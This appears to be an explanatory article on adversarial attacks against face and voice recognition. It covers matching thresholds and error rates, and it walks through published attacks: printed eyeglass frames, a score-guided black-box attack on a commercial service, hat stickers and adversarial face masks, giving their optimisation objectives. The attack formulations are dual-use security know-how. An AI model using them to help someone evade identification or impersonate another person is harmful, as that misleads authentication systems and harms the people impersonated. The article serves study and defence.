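# Adversarial attacks on face and voice recognition, and whether biometric authentication is still secure

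## How do face and voice systems decide who someone is?

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by physical or behavioural traits, such as their face, voice, fingerprints or way of walking. People use it to unlock phones, access bank accounts and pass through airport gates. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system give the wrong answer. In the best-known form, the attacker uses the mathematics of the recognition model to work out what to present to the camera or microphone.

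Automated face recognition goes back to the 1960s, when operators still had to mark the landmarks of each face by hand. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025), Takeo Kanade built the first fully automated system in 1973. For most of the time since then, engineers chose what the computer should measure, first distances between facial landmarks and later patterns of texture. In the 2010s, neural networks replaced these hand-chosen measurements with ones learned from very large collections of photographs. Voice recognition also moved from measurements chosen by engineers to learned ones.

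### From the sensor to a template

When a customer enrols in face login for a banking app, for example, the app takes a picture of her, computes a template from it and stores the template. At each later login, the app takes a new picture, computes a new template in the same way and compares it with the stored one.

The camera produces a grid of pixel values, many of which belong to the background. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and shifts the picture so that they fall in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential face recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

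When someone logs in by voice, the microphone typically delivers 16,000 measurements of the sound each second. Software finds the stretches that contain speech, and many systems convert them into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. Some systems require a fixed phrase, while others accept any speech. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* because a fixed phrase is easier to record and replay.

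A neural network then turns the prepared sample into a template. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst, 2026) describes a face network that produces a template of 512 numbers for each picture. It was trained on about 5.8 million photographs of 85,742 people. Each person is assigned a reference direction during training, and every photograph leads to a small correction that moves its template towards the right person's direction and away from everyone else's. The researchers removed anyone who appeared in their tests from the training data. Most of a bank's customers are also absent from the data used to train its system. The network learns a general way of measuring faces, so a new customer can enrol without any retraining.

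Nobody chose what each of the 512 numbers stands for. Kim and colleagues point out that these networks combine every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one template, which makes it hard to tell which cues produced a match. An attacker can therefore search for patterns that change the numbers but that no human would recognize as facial features.

### The score and the threshold

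To compare a new template *a* with a stored template *b*, systems commonly compute the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score *s* is 1 when the two templates point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. If it reaches the threshold τ, the app accepts the customer. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice verification system as two procedures. Enrolment computes a template *t* = F(*v*) from a recording *v* and stores it. Verification computes F(*v′*) from a new recording *v′* and accepts if the result is close enough to *t*. The comparison does not test whether the sample came from a living person at the sensor, so many systems add a separate liveness check.

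A threshold applies only to the model it was set for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that each algorithm has its own scale for scores, so scores from different algorithms cannot be compared. When Hwang and colleagues set the threshold by the same rule for five voice models, they got five different values.

The banking app performs verification, which means it checks the customer's claim to be a particular person. Identification searches a whole gallery of enrolled people for a match to an unknown face or voice. In a closed search, the person is known to be in the gallery, and the system only has to rank the candidates. In an open search, such as one against a watch list, the person may not be in the gallery, so the correct result may be no match.

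### How the threshold trades one error for the other

Two pictures of the same person never give identical templates, because light, pose, age and camera all differ. Any threshold therefore produces some errors. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

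Belabbaci and colleagues measured both on IJB-C, a public test set of photographs and video frames made difficult by blur, poor light and partly covered faces. The rows below show one model at three thresholds, with the strictest at the bottom.

| False match rate | Strangers accepted per million comparisons | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.35% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.42% |
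| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5.17% |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the number of accepted strangers falls a hundredfold, while refusals of the right person slightly more than double. A customer the app refuses can also try again or use a password, so operators usually choose a low false match rate. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for US government services, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower for every demographic group and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. The model in the table would meet both standards at its middle setting but miss the 5% one at its strictest, though IJB-C is probably harder than a login by a customer holding her own phone.

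Voice researchers usually report one number instead, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both rates are equal. The standard test is VoxCeleb1, a collection of speech from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that the equal error rate on VoxCeleb1's original test list fell from 8.8% with i-vectors, an older statistical method, to 0.8% with the neural network ECAPA-TDNN. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025) reports 0.12%.

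These figures depend heavily on the recordings. The same w2v-BERT work reports an equal error rate of 4.67% on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese speech. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested a network with a published rate of 0.29% on full recordings and measured 1.60% on four-second clips, although they do not attribute the whole difference to length. Their retrained version had a rate of 0.35% on four-second clips and 1.99% in a stress test with 26 kinds of noise, filtering and compression. Even a rate of 0.35% would let in roughly one stranger in 290, so a bank that wanted 1 in 10,000 would have to set a stricter threshold and refuse more genuine customers.

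### One stranger, and a gallery of 100,000

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 means that a stranger who presents his own face under a customer's name has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted. If a hundred different strangers each try once, the chance that at least one gets in is about 1%.

The same rate produces many more false matches in a search. Suppose the police search a gallery of 100,000 people for someone who is not in it. The system makes 100,000 comparisons, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, and should return about ten wrong people. If the comparisons were independent, only about one such search in 22,000 would return no false matches. Reducing the chance of any false match in that search to 1% would require a rate of around 1 in ten million per comparison. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the general rule that the chance of a false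 match in a search is about the false match rate multiplied by the size of the gallery, as long as that product is much less than one. The rule is a model, and NIST gives examples of one algorithm that follows it and one that does not.

British police have faced this trade-off with real suspects. Forces compare pictures with more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. A review for the Home Office found that the system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, and police chiefs raised the threshold for a match. DESIblitz, citing The Guardian, reports that the share of searches with any potential match then dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month. The Home Office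 also relies on human review, in which a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match. People still miss some mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a misidentification by face recognition.

### What the false match rate leaves out

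All of these calculations assume what standards term a zero-effort impostor, someone who presents their own face or voice without trying to imitate anyone. NIST specifies that its required rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to this case. It allows biometrics only alongside a physical device, such as a phone or a security key, partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, made the same clarification in its certification rules. The revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) shows that in April 2017 its editors replaced the term "Active Impostor Attempt" with "Zero-Effort Impostor Attempt".

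The false match rate measures how often a system wrongly accepts ordinary faces or voices. An attacker can present anything the sensor can capture, including inputs that no test set contains, so a better score on the ordinary test does not show that the system can resist attack. A stranger also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit PIN, but the PIN would give little protection if the lock reported after every guess whether it was closer than the last. A match score can give an attacker that kind of hint.

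### How an adversarial example works

Write s(x) for the score that an input *x* obtains against the customer's template. Each value in *x* is a pixel or a sound sample. The network consists of operations that one can differentiate, so anyone who holds a copy can compute the gradient ∇s(x), a list with one entry per input value that gives the rate at which the score rises as that value increases. Developers use the same calculus in training, where they hold the pictures fixed and adjust the network. The attacker holds the network fixed and adjusts the picture. For a small change δ,

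s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x) · δ

If no single value may change by more than a small amount ε, the best choice is to move every value by ε in the direction given by its gradient entry. Three seconds of speech contain 48,000 values. Suppose the permitted change to each one can shift the score by 0.00001. With random noise of that size, the upward and downward shifts mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.002. When every change follows the gradient, the shifts add up to 0.48, which can be enough to turn a stranger into a match on a scale that ends at 1. The approximation holds only close to *x*, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

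The result is an adversarial example. The arithmetic also explains why a system can handle noise and compression well, as the voice network of Borodin and colleagues does, and still fail against a deliberately chosen change of the same size. The change can be visible. The 2016 experiment used printed eyeglass frames that anyone could see, and the researchers limited the area they altered instead of the strength of the alteration.

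An attacker who wants to avoid recognition lowers the score against his own template until it drops below the threshold. This is called dodging, or obfuscation in Kilany and Mahfouz's terminology. An attacker who wants to impersonate someone raises the score against that person's template until it passes the threshold. Impersonation is usually harder because the attacker has to get close to one particular template rather than just move away from his own.

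In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute the gradient exactly. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that this is often possible in the real world, since companies seldom publish the models they use. A white-box result is best read as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. A black-box attacker has only the system's answers or a substitute model. If the answers include scores, the attacker can estimate which changes to the input would help by sending slightly different inputs and comparing the scores. Kamel and colleagues call this case grey-box and keep "black-box" for systems that return only accept or reject. Hwang and colleagues observe that cloud services often send scores to the client program even when the user sees only a yes or no.

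The other black-box method is to build the adversarial example on a model the attacker owns and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works against a different model. Transfer happens because networks trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn similar decision boundaries. How often it works depends on how similar the two models and their training data are.

### Where an attacker can act

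An attacker has to get an adversarial example to the model, and can interfere with the customer's login at several points. The most obvious is in front of the sensor. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a mask or a screen, plays a recording through a loudspeaker, or wears an object with a pattern chosen by an optimisation procedure. Light, angle and room echo distort whatever the attacker presents. An injection attack avoids that distortion by feeding false images or audio into the channel behind the camera or microphone, so the model receives the attacker's data unchanged.

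An attacker can compromise the model itself before anyone logs in. In data poisoning, the attacker adds chosen samples to the training data, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the finished model accept whoever presents it. Kamel and colleagues note that poisoned models often perform normally on clean test data, so an accuracy test would probably not detect the poisoning.

An attacker who steals a stored template can attempt template inversion, which means reconstructing a face or voice that produces the same numbers. Someone with write access to the database can also replace a user's template with their own. NIST recommends comparing samples on the user's own device where possible, because a central store allows larger-scale attacks. It adds that methods for revoking a template like a password exist but are not widely available.

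The remaining point of attack is enrolment. An impostor may register his own face under somebody else's name, or two people may submit a morph, a photograph that blends their faces closely enough for both to match it. NIST (2019) tested morph detection in a separate track, alongside verification and identification. Once a bad enrolment has been accepted, the attacker can log in with his unaltered face because it matches the template on file.

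## How did printed eyeglasses defeat face recognition in 2016?

In October 2016, *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, showed that printed eyeglass frames could make a face recognition model fail to recognize the wearer or misidentify him as someone else, in one case a film actress. People had already fooled such systems with masks, printed photographs and heavy make-up, but a guard might notice these. The four researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, wanted an attack that worked through a real camera and looked like an ordinary accessory to bystanders. They also wanted the wearer to be able to blame the computer if questioned.

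In most of the work, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model's internals (a white-box attack). They also assumed that she could not tamper with its training and could change only her own appearance.

### The models and the people they knew

The researchers started with a published 39-layer network, trained on about 2.6 million pictures to recognise 2,622 celebrities. It had not been trained on the researchers' own faces, so they could not use it to test dodging in person, because a model always misidentifies someone it was not trained to recognise. They therefore built two models by keeping the first 37 layers and training a new final stage on about 40 pictures per person. One model recognised ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The other recognised 143 people, three of the researchers and 140 celebrities. On pictures held back from training, the models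 identified the right person 97.43% and 96.75% of the time, respectively.

Unlike a banking app, which compares a new template with a stored one, these models divide a total probability of 1 among the people they were trained to recognize and output the most probable person. In this closed search, the output is always one of those people unless the operator adds a threshold that the top probability must reach.

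### Why a change that works on screen fails on paper

The researchers first edited the pixels of digital photographs. When they could alter the whole face, every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded against the 2,622-person model. The alterations averaged 1.7 per pixel, which is probably too small for a human to see. But when the team printed such a pattern and scanned it back in, the average pixel changed by 22.9. The printer's errors were more than ten times as large as the alterations, and nobody could paint a face precisely enough to reproduce them.

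So they confined the alteration to a pair of thick-rimmed glasses. The frames covered only about 6.5% of the image, but they could have strong colours because people expect glasses to be coloured. In digital tests, this restriction reduced the attack's success only slightly. With the frames alone, attackers avoided recognition by all three models in every attempt. They impersonated randomly chosen targets in every attempt against the two smaller models and in 91.67% of attempts against the largest. The researchers suspect that when a model is trained to recognise thousands of people, some of them lie between the attacker and the target, so the model identifies the altered picture as a third person before it resembles the target closely enough.

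A pattern that works digitally can fail once printed, even in newer attacks. *TRAP* (2026), which uses printed patches to mislead models that control robots, reports that a patch optimised only on screen generally stops working after printing. The 2016 team addressed this problem by including the limits of faces, cameras and printers in the quantity that the computer minimises.

### The objective, term by term

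Let *x* be a photograph of the wearer, *r* the colours of the frames, and *x + r* the photograph with the frames drawn on. Let f(x, c) be the model's output for person *c*. The classification loss is

L(x, c) = −log( exp f(x, c) / Σₖ exp f(x, k) )

where the sum runs over everyone the model knows. The loss is low when the output for *c* is high compared with all the others. To impersonate a target *t*, the attacker looks for the colours *r* that make L(x + r, t) as small as possible. To dodge, she makes the loss for her own identity as large as possible. In both cases she starts from frames of a single colour, computes the gradient and adjusts the colours a little at each step.

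A pattern fitted to one photograph can depend on details that disappear when the wearer tilts his head or changes his expression. The researchers therefore took a set *X* of photographs of each wearer and searched for one pattern that worked on all of them, which means minimising the sum

Σ L(x + r, t), over every photograph x in X

Glasses also slip and tilt on the nose, so at every step the program moved the frames by a few pixels and rotated them by a few degrees before drawing them on the face. A pattern that worked only when each coloured dot sat at one exact point failed in most of these positions, and the optimisation moved away from it.

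The second term deals with the camera. An optimiser left to itself may place very different colours on neighbouring pixels, and a camera blurs such fine contrasts or loses them in noise. The total variation measures how much each pixel *r(i, j)* differs from its neighbours below and beside it:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))² )

The researchers kept the frame's total variation low, which means they limited how much neighbouring pixels differed in colour. An evenly coloured frame has a total variation of 0. In a checkerboard of black and white pixels, with values from 0 to 1, each pixel adds about 1.4. Keeping the total low produces broad patches of colour that still show up in a photograph. The researchers also expected smooth patches to look more natural.

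The third term deals with the printer, which can produce only some of the colours a screen can show. The team printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the colours in the photograph to a representative set *P* of 30. They then defined a non-printability score for each pixel colour *q*:

NPS(q) = Π |q − p|, over every colour p in P

The score is the product of these distances, so it is 0 when *q* matches any printable colour and large only when *q* is far from all of them. The score of the frames is the sum of their pixels' scores. Without this term, the optimiser can rely on a colour that the printer will replace with another.

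Put together, the attacker minimises

Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where the constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much smoothness and printability count against fooling the model. Printers also shift the colours they can produce. After the optimisation, the team looked up which colour to request in order to get the one they wanted on paper.

Both added terms remained in use after the experiment. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses a smoothness term and a variant of the printability score to make printed patches that confuse cameras in unstaffed shops.

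### What happened when the researchers wore the glasses

Three of the researchers, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each sat for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. One session, without the frames, supplied the set of photographs *X*, and there was one session for each attack. Printing a pair cost about $0.22, and computing the pattern took up to about four and a half hours on a laptop. The computer chose the impersonation targets at random.

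Without the frames, both models recognised all three researchers in every photograph. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. The last column counts only the successes in which the model's probability for the target also reached a realistic threshold.

| People the model knew | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
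| 10 | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Sharif | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone, but success at impersonation depended on who was impersonating whom, and neither age nor sex explains the pattern. The model misidentified Bhagavatula, a 24-year-old South Asian woman, as Sharif, a Middle Eastern man of the same age, in most photographs, while Sharif usually failed to pass for Clive Owen. The researchers concluded that some targets are particularly hard for some people to impersonate, but thought more refined attacks would do better.

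In the case that attracts the most attention, Bauer, a white man of 41, passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs when the model only had to rank her first. The team then set a threshold of 0.85 for the ten-person model. At that setting, it accepted the right person 92.31% of the time and never accepted a zero-effort impostor in the test data. Bauer's success rate fell to 48.48%, and the two weak impersonations, of Owen and Powell, fell to zero. The frames for Malkovich and Daly still worked in every photograph, so an operator could not have relied on the threshold alone.

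The 143-person model's threshold of 0.90 was also lenient by a bank's standards. At that threshold, the model accepted the wrong person in 0.4% of cases, forty times the 1 in 10,000 that NIST allows. When the researchers tried to bring false acceptances down to zero, it accepted the right person only 41.42% of the time.

The ten-person model recognized Sharif in every photograph when he wore printed frames of the usual size. He was the only person in its training pictures who wore glasses, and the team suspected that the model had learned to associate glasses with him. He avoided recognition only with larger frames, which covered 10% of the image and were easier to notice. He also needed larger frames to impersonate Clive Owen.

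The percentages are less precise than they look, because each comes from a few dozen similar photographs of one person in one pair of glasses on one occasion. They measure how consistently a given pair works, and six pairs are too few to estimate how often an attacker would succeed with a new target.

### Attacking a commercial service without seeing inside it

The team also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial cloud-based face recognition service. They uploaded the training pictures of their ten people, and the service trained its own model. For each new picture, it returned the three most likely names with confidence scores.

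The researchers had no gradient to follow, so they used particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocking birds. The program drew 25 pairs of randomly coloured glasses onto the attacker's photograph and sent all 25 versions to the service. It then shifted each pair's colours towards that pair's best version so far and towards the best pair overall, with some randomness added. A pair counted as better if it moved the target up the list or brought the target's score closer to the top score. When the target was missing from the three names, the scores couldn't guide the search, so the program first aimed at another person who did appear, since this might bring the target onto the list.

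The researchers tested four pairs of attacker and target. They drew two at random and chose the other two because the target was not among the first three names the service returned. They ran the attack three times on each pair, and every run succeeded. On average, it took 134 queries to get a picture of Drew Barrymore identified as Bhagavatula, 109 to get Clive Owen identified as Bauer, and 59 to get a fourth researcher identified as Owen. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so its limit would not have stopped the attack.

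The last combination, in which the same researcher impersonated Sharif, took 25 queries. The search began with 25 random pairs of glasses, which suggests that one of them already worked before any optimisation. It seems that a commercial model choosing among ten people can be quite easy to fool. The experiment shows that an attacker can find a successful image using only the model's scores, but the team did not print any of these glasses, so it doesn't show whether they would work in front of a camera.

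### Hiding from the face detector

A system must find a face before it can recognise it. The team's last experiment attacked the Viola-Jones detector, at the time the most widely used program for finding faces in pictures. It examines many small windows of an image and passes each through a series of stages, from simple to complex. A window counts as a face only if every stage accepts it, so an attacker can hide a face by making just one stage reject it.

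Each stage adds up the scores from many simple tests and accepts the window if the total exceeds a limit. Each test checks whether a feature, such as the contrast between two areas, is above a fixed value, and its score jumps from one number to another at that value. Because a jump has no useful gradient, the researchers replaced each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, which let them calculate which pixels to change to bring the total below the limit.

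The team tried this on 20 frontal photographs of celebrities. Changing only the pixels of the face hid 19 of them from the detector, but the average change of 16.06 per pixel was large enough to see. When the team first added accessories to the pictures (glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, black paint under the eyes and a winter hat), they hid all 20 with an average change of 3.01. This experiment was also digital. It still required changing the pixels of the face and accessories, and those changes were much smaller than the errors the team had measured in printing and scanning. A person who put on the wig and the hat might well still be detected.

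### How much the 2016 experiment established

The experiment showed that a wearable object can carry an adversarial example through a real camera, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack would work on a phone or at an airport gate. The ten-person model had to name one of ten people, so Bauer only had to match Jovovich more closely than the other nine. A verification system would compare him with her stored template and could reject him even if no other enrolled person was a closer match. The tests with a threshold address part of this difference. However, the attack was harder in one respect, because the models had learned to recognise the wearers as themselves. An attacker unknown to the system would not have to overcome that.

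The researchers acknowledged that they had controlled the light and the distance, which an attacker facing a street camera cannot do. They had not added a liveness check to any of the models. Such checks can stop masks and printed photographs, as Sharif and colleagues point out, but a check that looks only for signs of life might accept someone wearing printed glasses, because the wearer is a live person. The researchers also had not asked anyone whether the glasses looked suspicious, and wrote that only a study with human participants could settle this.

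None of the five sessions also tested the wearers in ordinary frames, so the results do not separate the effect of the optimised colours from the effect of wearing any glasses. That effect can be large. With Face++, randomly coloured glasses were enough for dodging in several pictures. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) later searched for realistic changes to a face that would fool ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, and many of the successful changes simply added or removed glasses. This casts doubt on the dodging results, since plain glasses may be enough to stop a model from recognising someone. It does not cast the same doubt on the impersonation results, because plain glasses are very unlikely to make a model identify the wearer as John Malkovich in every photograph.

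Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised a different objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, about who would use such an attack. They imagine a building where cameras look for banned visitors and guards, who do not know the banned faces, watch for odd behaviour. An attacker can choose any disguise that leaves a believable, mostly uncovered face, so he has no reason to stay close to his usual appearance. If there are no guards, he does not need to look normal at all. On this view, inconspicuous glasses are useful mainly where somebody is watching but not closely, and even there they compete with ordinary disguises. The objection has more force for dodging than for impersonation, because a disguise can easily make someone unrecognisable, but making a model accept him as one chosen person is harder.

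### Frames drawn by a neural network

The same four researchers addressed some of these points in a second project. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) described a new way to design the frames, and a longer journal version, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, followed in 2019. The researchers had found that smooth colours were not enough to make glasses look real, and that nobody could write a formula for whether a pair looked like something a shop would sell, so they trained a network to learn this from examples.

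The method builds on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. A generator *G* turns a short list of random numbers *z* into a picture of glasses. A discriminator *D* tries to tell these pictures from real designs, and D(G(z)) is close to 1 when it takes a generated pair for a real one. The team added a third network, the face recognition model *F*, which they left unchanged. They trained the generator to minimise

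Σ log(1 − D(G(z))) − κ · Σ A(x + G(z))

The first part falls when the glasses look real, and the second rewards glasses that fool the face model, *F*. For impersonation, *A* is the probability *F* gives to the target minus the total probability it gives to everyone else. For dodging, *A* is the total probability *F* gives to everyone other than the wearer minus the probability it gives to the wearer. The constant κ balances realism against fooling the model.

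To get examples of real designs, the researchers collected 26,520 pictures from web searches. They kept the 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background and transferred the colours and textures to frames of one fixed shape. They also replaced every colour their printer could not produce with the nearest one it could, so the generator learned printable designs from the start. During training, the wearers used 3D-printed frames with small markers, which let the program fit the pattern to the angle of the head in each photograph.

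This time the team tested the effect of ordinary glasses on four models, using two network designs, VGG and OpenFace, each trained to recognise either 10 or 143 people. Realistic glasses without adversarial colours caused the 10-person VGG model to misidentify the wearer 7.81% of the time and the 143-person version 26.87% of the time. They caused the wearer to be identified as a chosen target less than 1% of the time. The researchers then retrained the models with glasses added to the training pictures, which reduced the VGG misidentification rates to at most 4.60%. The OpenFace models remained weaker, and ordinary glasses still fooled the 143-person version about 22% of the time.

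The same three authors wore the new frames and moved their heads up and down, side to side and in circles while a camera filmed them. They repeated the attacks with frames made by the 2016 method. The averages below come from the journal version, and the last row comes from its study of human observers.

| Test | 2016 method | Generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging with a moving head | 67% | 97% |
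| Impersonation with a moving head | 31% | 68% |
| Dodging in changing light | no formal test | 96% |
| Impersonation in changing light | no formal test | 61% |
| Printed designs that people judged to be real | 34% | 45% |

Once heads moved more, the older glasses lost much of their effect. For Sharif, they failed to dodge three of the four models in every frame of video. The generated glasses did far better, though the average for impersonation overstates their success. When an impersonation failed, usually because the design contained extreme colours that would not print, the researchers drew another target at random. They tried 22 targets to get the 12 results in the average. If each of the ten abandoned attempts counts as zero, the average falls to about 37%. The researchers also appear to have tested the older method only on the 12 final targets, on which the new method had already had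 some success.

As before, requiring a minimum probability reduced the number of successful impersonations. In four of the 12 impersonations, no frame of video reached the probability that a careful operator would require. In one of those four, Bauer's second attempt at Milla Jovovich, the model ranked Jovovich first in 88% of the frames but never with enough confidence. In the other eight, more than a fifth of the frames passed. That is enough to worry an operator who lets people try repeatedly, and Sharif and colleagues (2019) conclude that some attacks would probably fool even a conservatively tuned system.

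To test the glasses in changing light, the team varied a lamp from the brightness of a dim corridor to that of a well-lit shop. They had measured how the printed colours change with brightness and included this in the training. Without it, Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. A statistical analysis of all the physical attacks also supported the use of the old printability term, since the odds of success at the least printable end of the scale were about a third of those at the most printable end. Turning away from the camera reduced success against the VGG models, with ten degrees roughly halving the odds. Tilting the head up or down increased success against the OpenFace models.

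### Would anyone notice the glasses?

The researchers showed 301 people in the United States pictures of eyeglass frames, 15 with real designs and 15 with designs generated by an algorithm, and asked which were real. Participants marked 61% of the real designs as real, compared with 47% of the generated ones. Frames from the 2016 method did clearly worse, and those for printed attacks were marked as real only 34% of the time. The best 14% of the generated designs for printing passed as real about as often as the better half of the real ones, so an attacker who can generate many designs and choose among them can do better than the averages suggest.

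The participants saw flat drawings of the glasses on a screen, with nobody wearing them, and knew that some of the designs were artificial. A guard at a door has no such warning, but he sees the whole person and perhaps a paper pattern glued to the frame. The study shows that the new designs are more convincing than the old ones, but it did not test how often a guard would stop the wearer.

### From one wearer and one model to many

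Each pair of glasses in 2016 was designed for one person to use against one model. The second project relaxed both limits, at least for dodging. The researchers trained generators on photographs of 100 people and selected the ten most effective designs. When they tested these designs on pictures of other people, 92% could dodge the larger VGG model with at least one design, and 94% could dodge the larger OpenFace model. Training on five people and using five designs was enough for more than half to dodge recognition. These tests were digital and counted a person as hidden if any design worked, so a real user would have to know which pair to wear.

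The team also tested whether frames made for one network design work against the other. In digital images, dodging transferred from VGG to OpenFace in 63% to 88% of cases, but from OpenFace to VGG in only 10% to 12%. With printed glasses, the rates were 44% to 52% from VGG to OpenFace and 20% to 28% in the other direction. Some of the success against OpenFace may come from wearing any glasses at all, since plain ones often confused it. The transfer test did not cover impersonation, which a thief would need to open someone else's account.

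The frames have since become a common test for face recognition systems. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used them to test defences, and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) designed new frames to attack FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace, networks that compare face templates instead of choosing from a fixed list of people.

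## Do wearable attacks work on newer face recognition?

Most newer face recognition systems use networks such as ArcFace (2018) to compare templates, unlike the fixed-list models of 2016. An impersonator's template therefore has to be close to the target's, whoever else is in the system.

### What the attacker has to achieve

Let *x* be a photograph of the attacker, *p* the pattern he wears, and A(x, p) the photograph with the pattern in place. The network F turns this picture into a template, and the attacker tries to change its cosine score:

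- Dodging: make cos(F(A(x, p)), *t* of the attacker) as small as possible.
- Impersonation: make cos(F(A(x, p)), *t* of the target) as large as possible.

*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula for dodging and impersonation, changing only its sign. Impersonation is harder, though. If templates of 512 numbers pointed in random directions, about 98% of pairs would score between −0.1 and 0.1, so an attacker can dodge by moving his template far enough in almost any direction. To impersonate someone, he has to move it into one small region around the target's template, while the uncovered part of his face still produces his own features.

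A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) reports that on one public test, ArcFace's threshold is 0.328 at a false match rate of 1 in 10 and 0.823 at 1 in 1,000. Dodging matters less for authentication. Someone who dodges a banking app only locks himself out, so the technique is mainly useful against watch lists and street cameras.

### A sticker on a hat

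Komkov and Petiushko attacked ArcFace with a rectangle of paper, printed in colour on an ordinary printer and stuck to a hat. They looked for colours that lowered the wearer's score against his own template, and kept the smoothness term from the 2016 work. They dropped the printability term because it made no difference in their experiments.

A flat sticker bends around the forehead and tilts with the hat, so the program curved the rectangular image into a parabola, tilted it and drew it on a photograph of the wearer. It repeated this with slightly different curves, tilts and positions, averaged the gradients over many versions and used the average to adjust the colours. The sticker worked best close to the eyes, so the wearers pulled their hats down. Many of the finished patterns looked like raised eyebrows.

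Ten people aged 5 to 36 wore the stickers in front of a camera. This was a white-box test, since the researchers had designed the stickers using the same copy of ArcFace they tested them on. They compared each person in the hat alone with the same person in the hat and sticker, which separates the effect of the pattern from that of the hat. In most cases, the sticker lowered the score by more than 0.5. Nine of the ten people scored below 0.2 with the sticker, too low to pass even the most lenient threshold in the range above. The two smallest drops were for children under ten, whose scores were already lower in the plain hat.

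Four of the wearers then tried the same stickers at different head angles and in different light. Their scores rose somewhat but stayed well below those for the hat alone. When the researchers gave the original photographs to other face networks, the stickers still lowered the scores, but by less. The researchers reported no success rates because these depend on the operator's threshold, so the test on other networks shows only that the wearers became less recognisable.

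### One mask for everyone

Each hat sticker suited one person. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, looked for a single pattern that would hide anyone who wore it on a fabric face mask. They minimised the average score over many people and conditions:

E[ cos(F(A(x, p, θ)), t(x)) ] + λ · TV(p)

Here *x* is one of 500 photographs of 100 people, t(x) is that person's template, and θ stands for random changes in the mask's position, brightness and contrast. TV is the total variation, which keeps the pattern smooth. The program reconstructed each face in three dimensions so that the mask would follow the nose and chin.

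Thirty volunteers walked down a corridor towards a security camera, once in each mask and once without any. The researchers had enrolled them with pictures that included digitally added masks, which made evading recognition harder. The table shows how often the system recognised them in the frames where it found a face.

| What the volunteers wore | Frames with correct recognition |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
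| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Mask showing a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask showing a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% |

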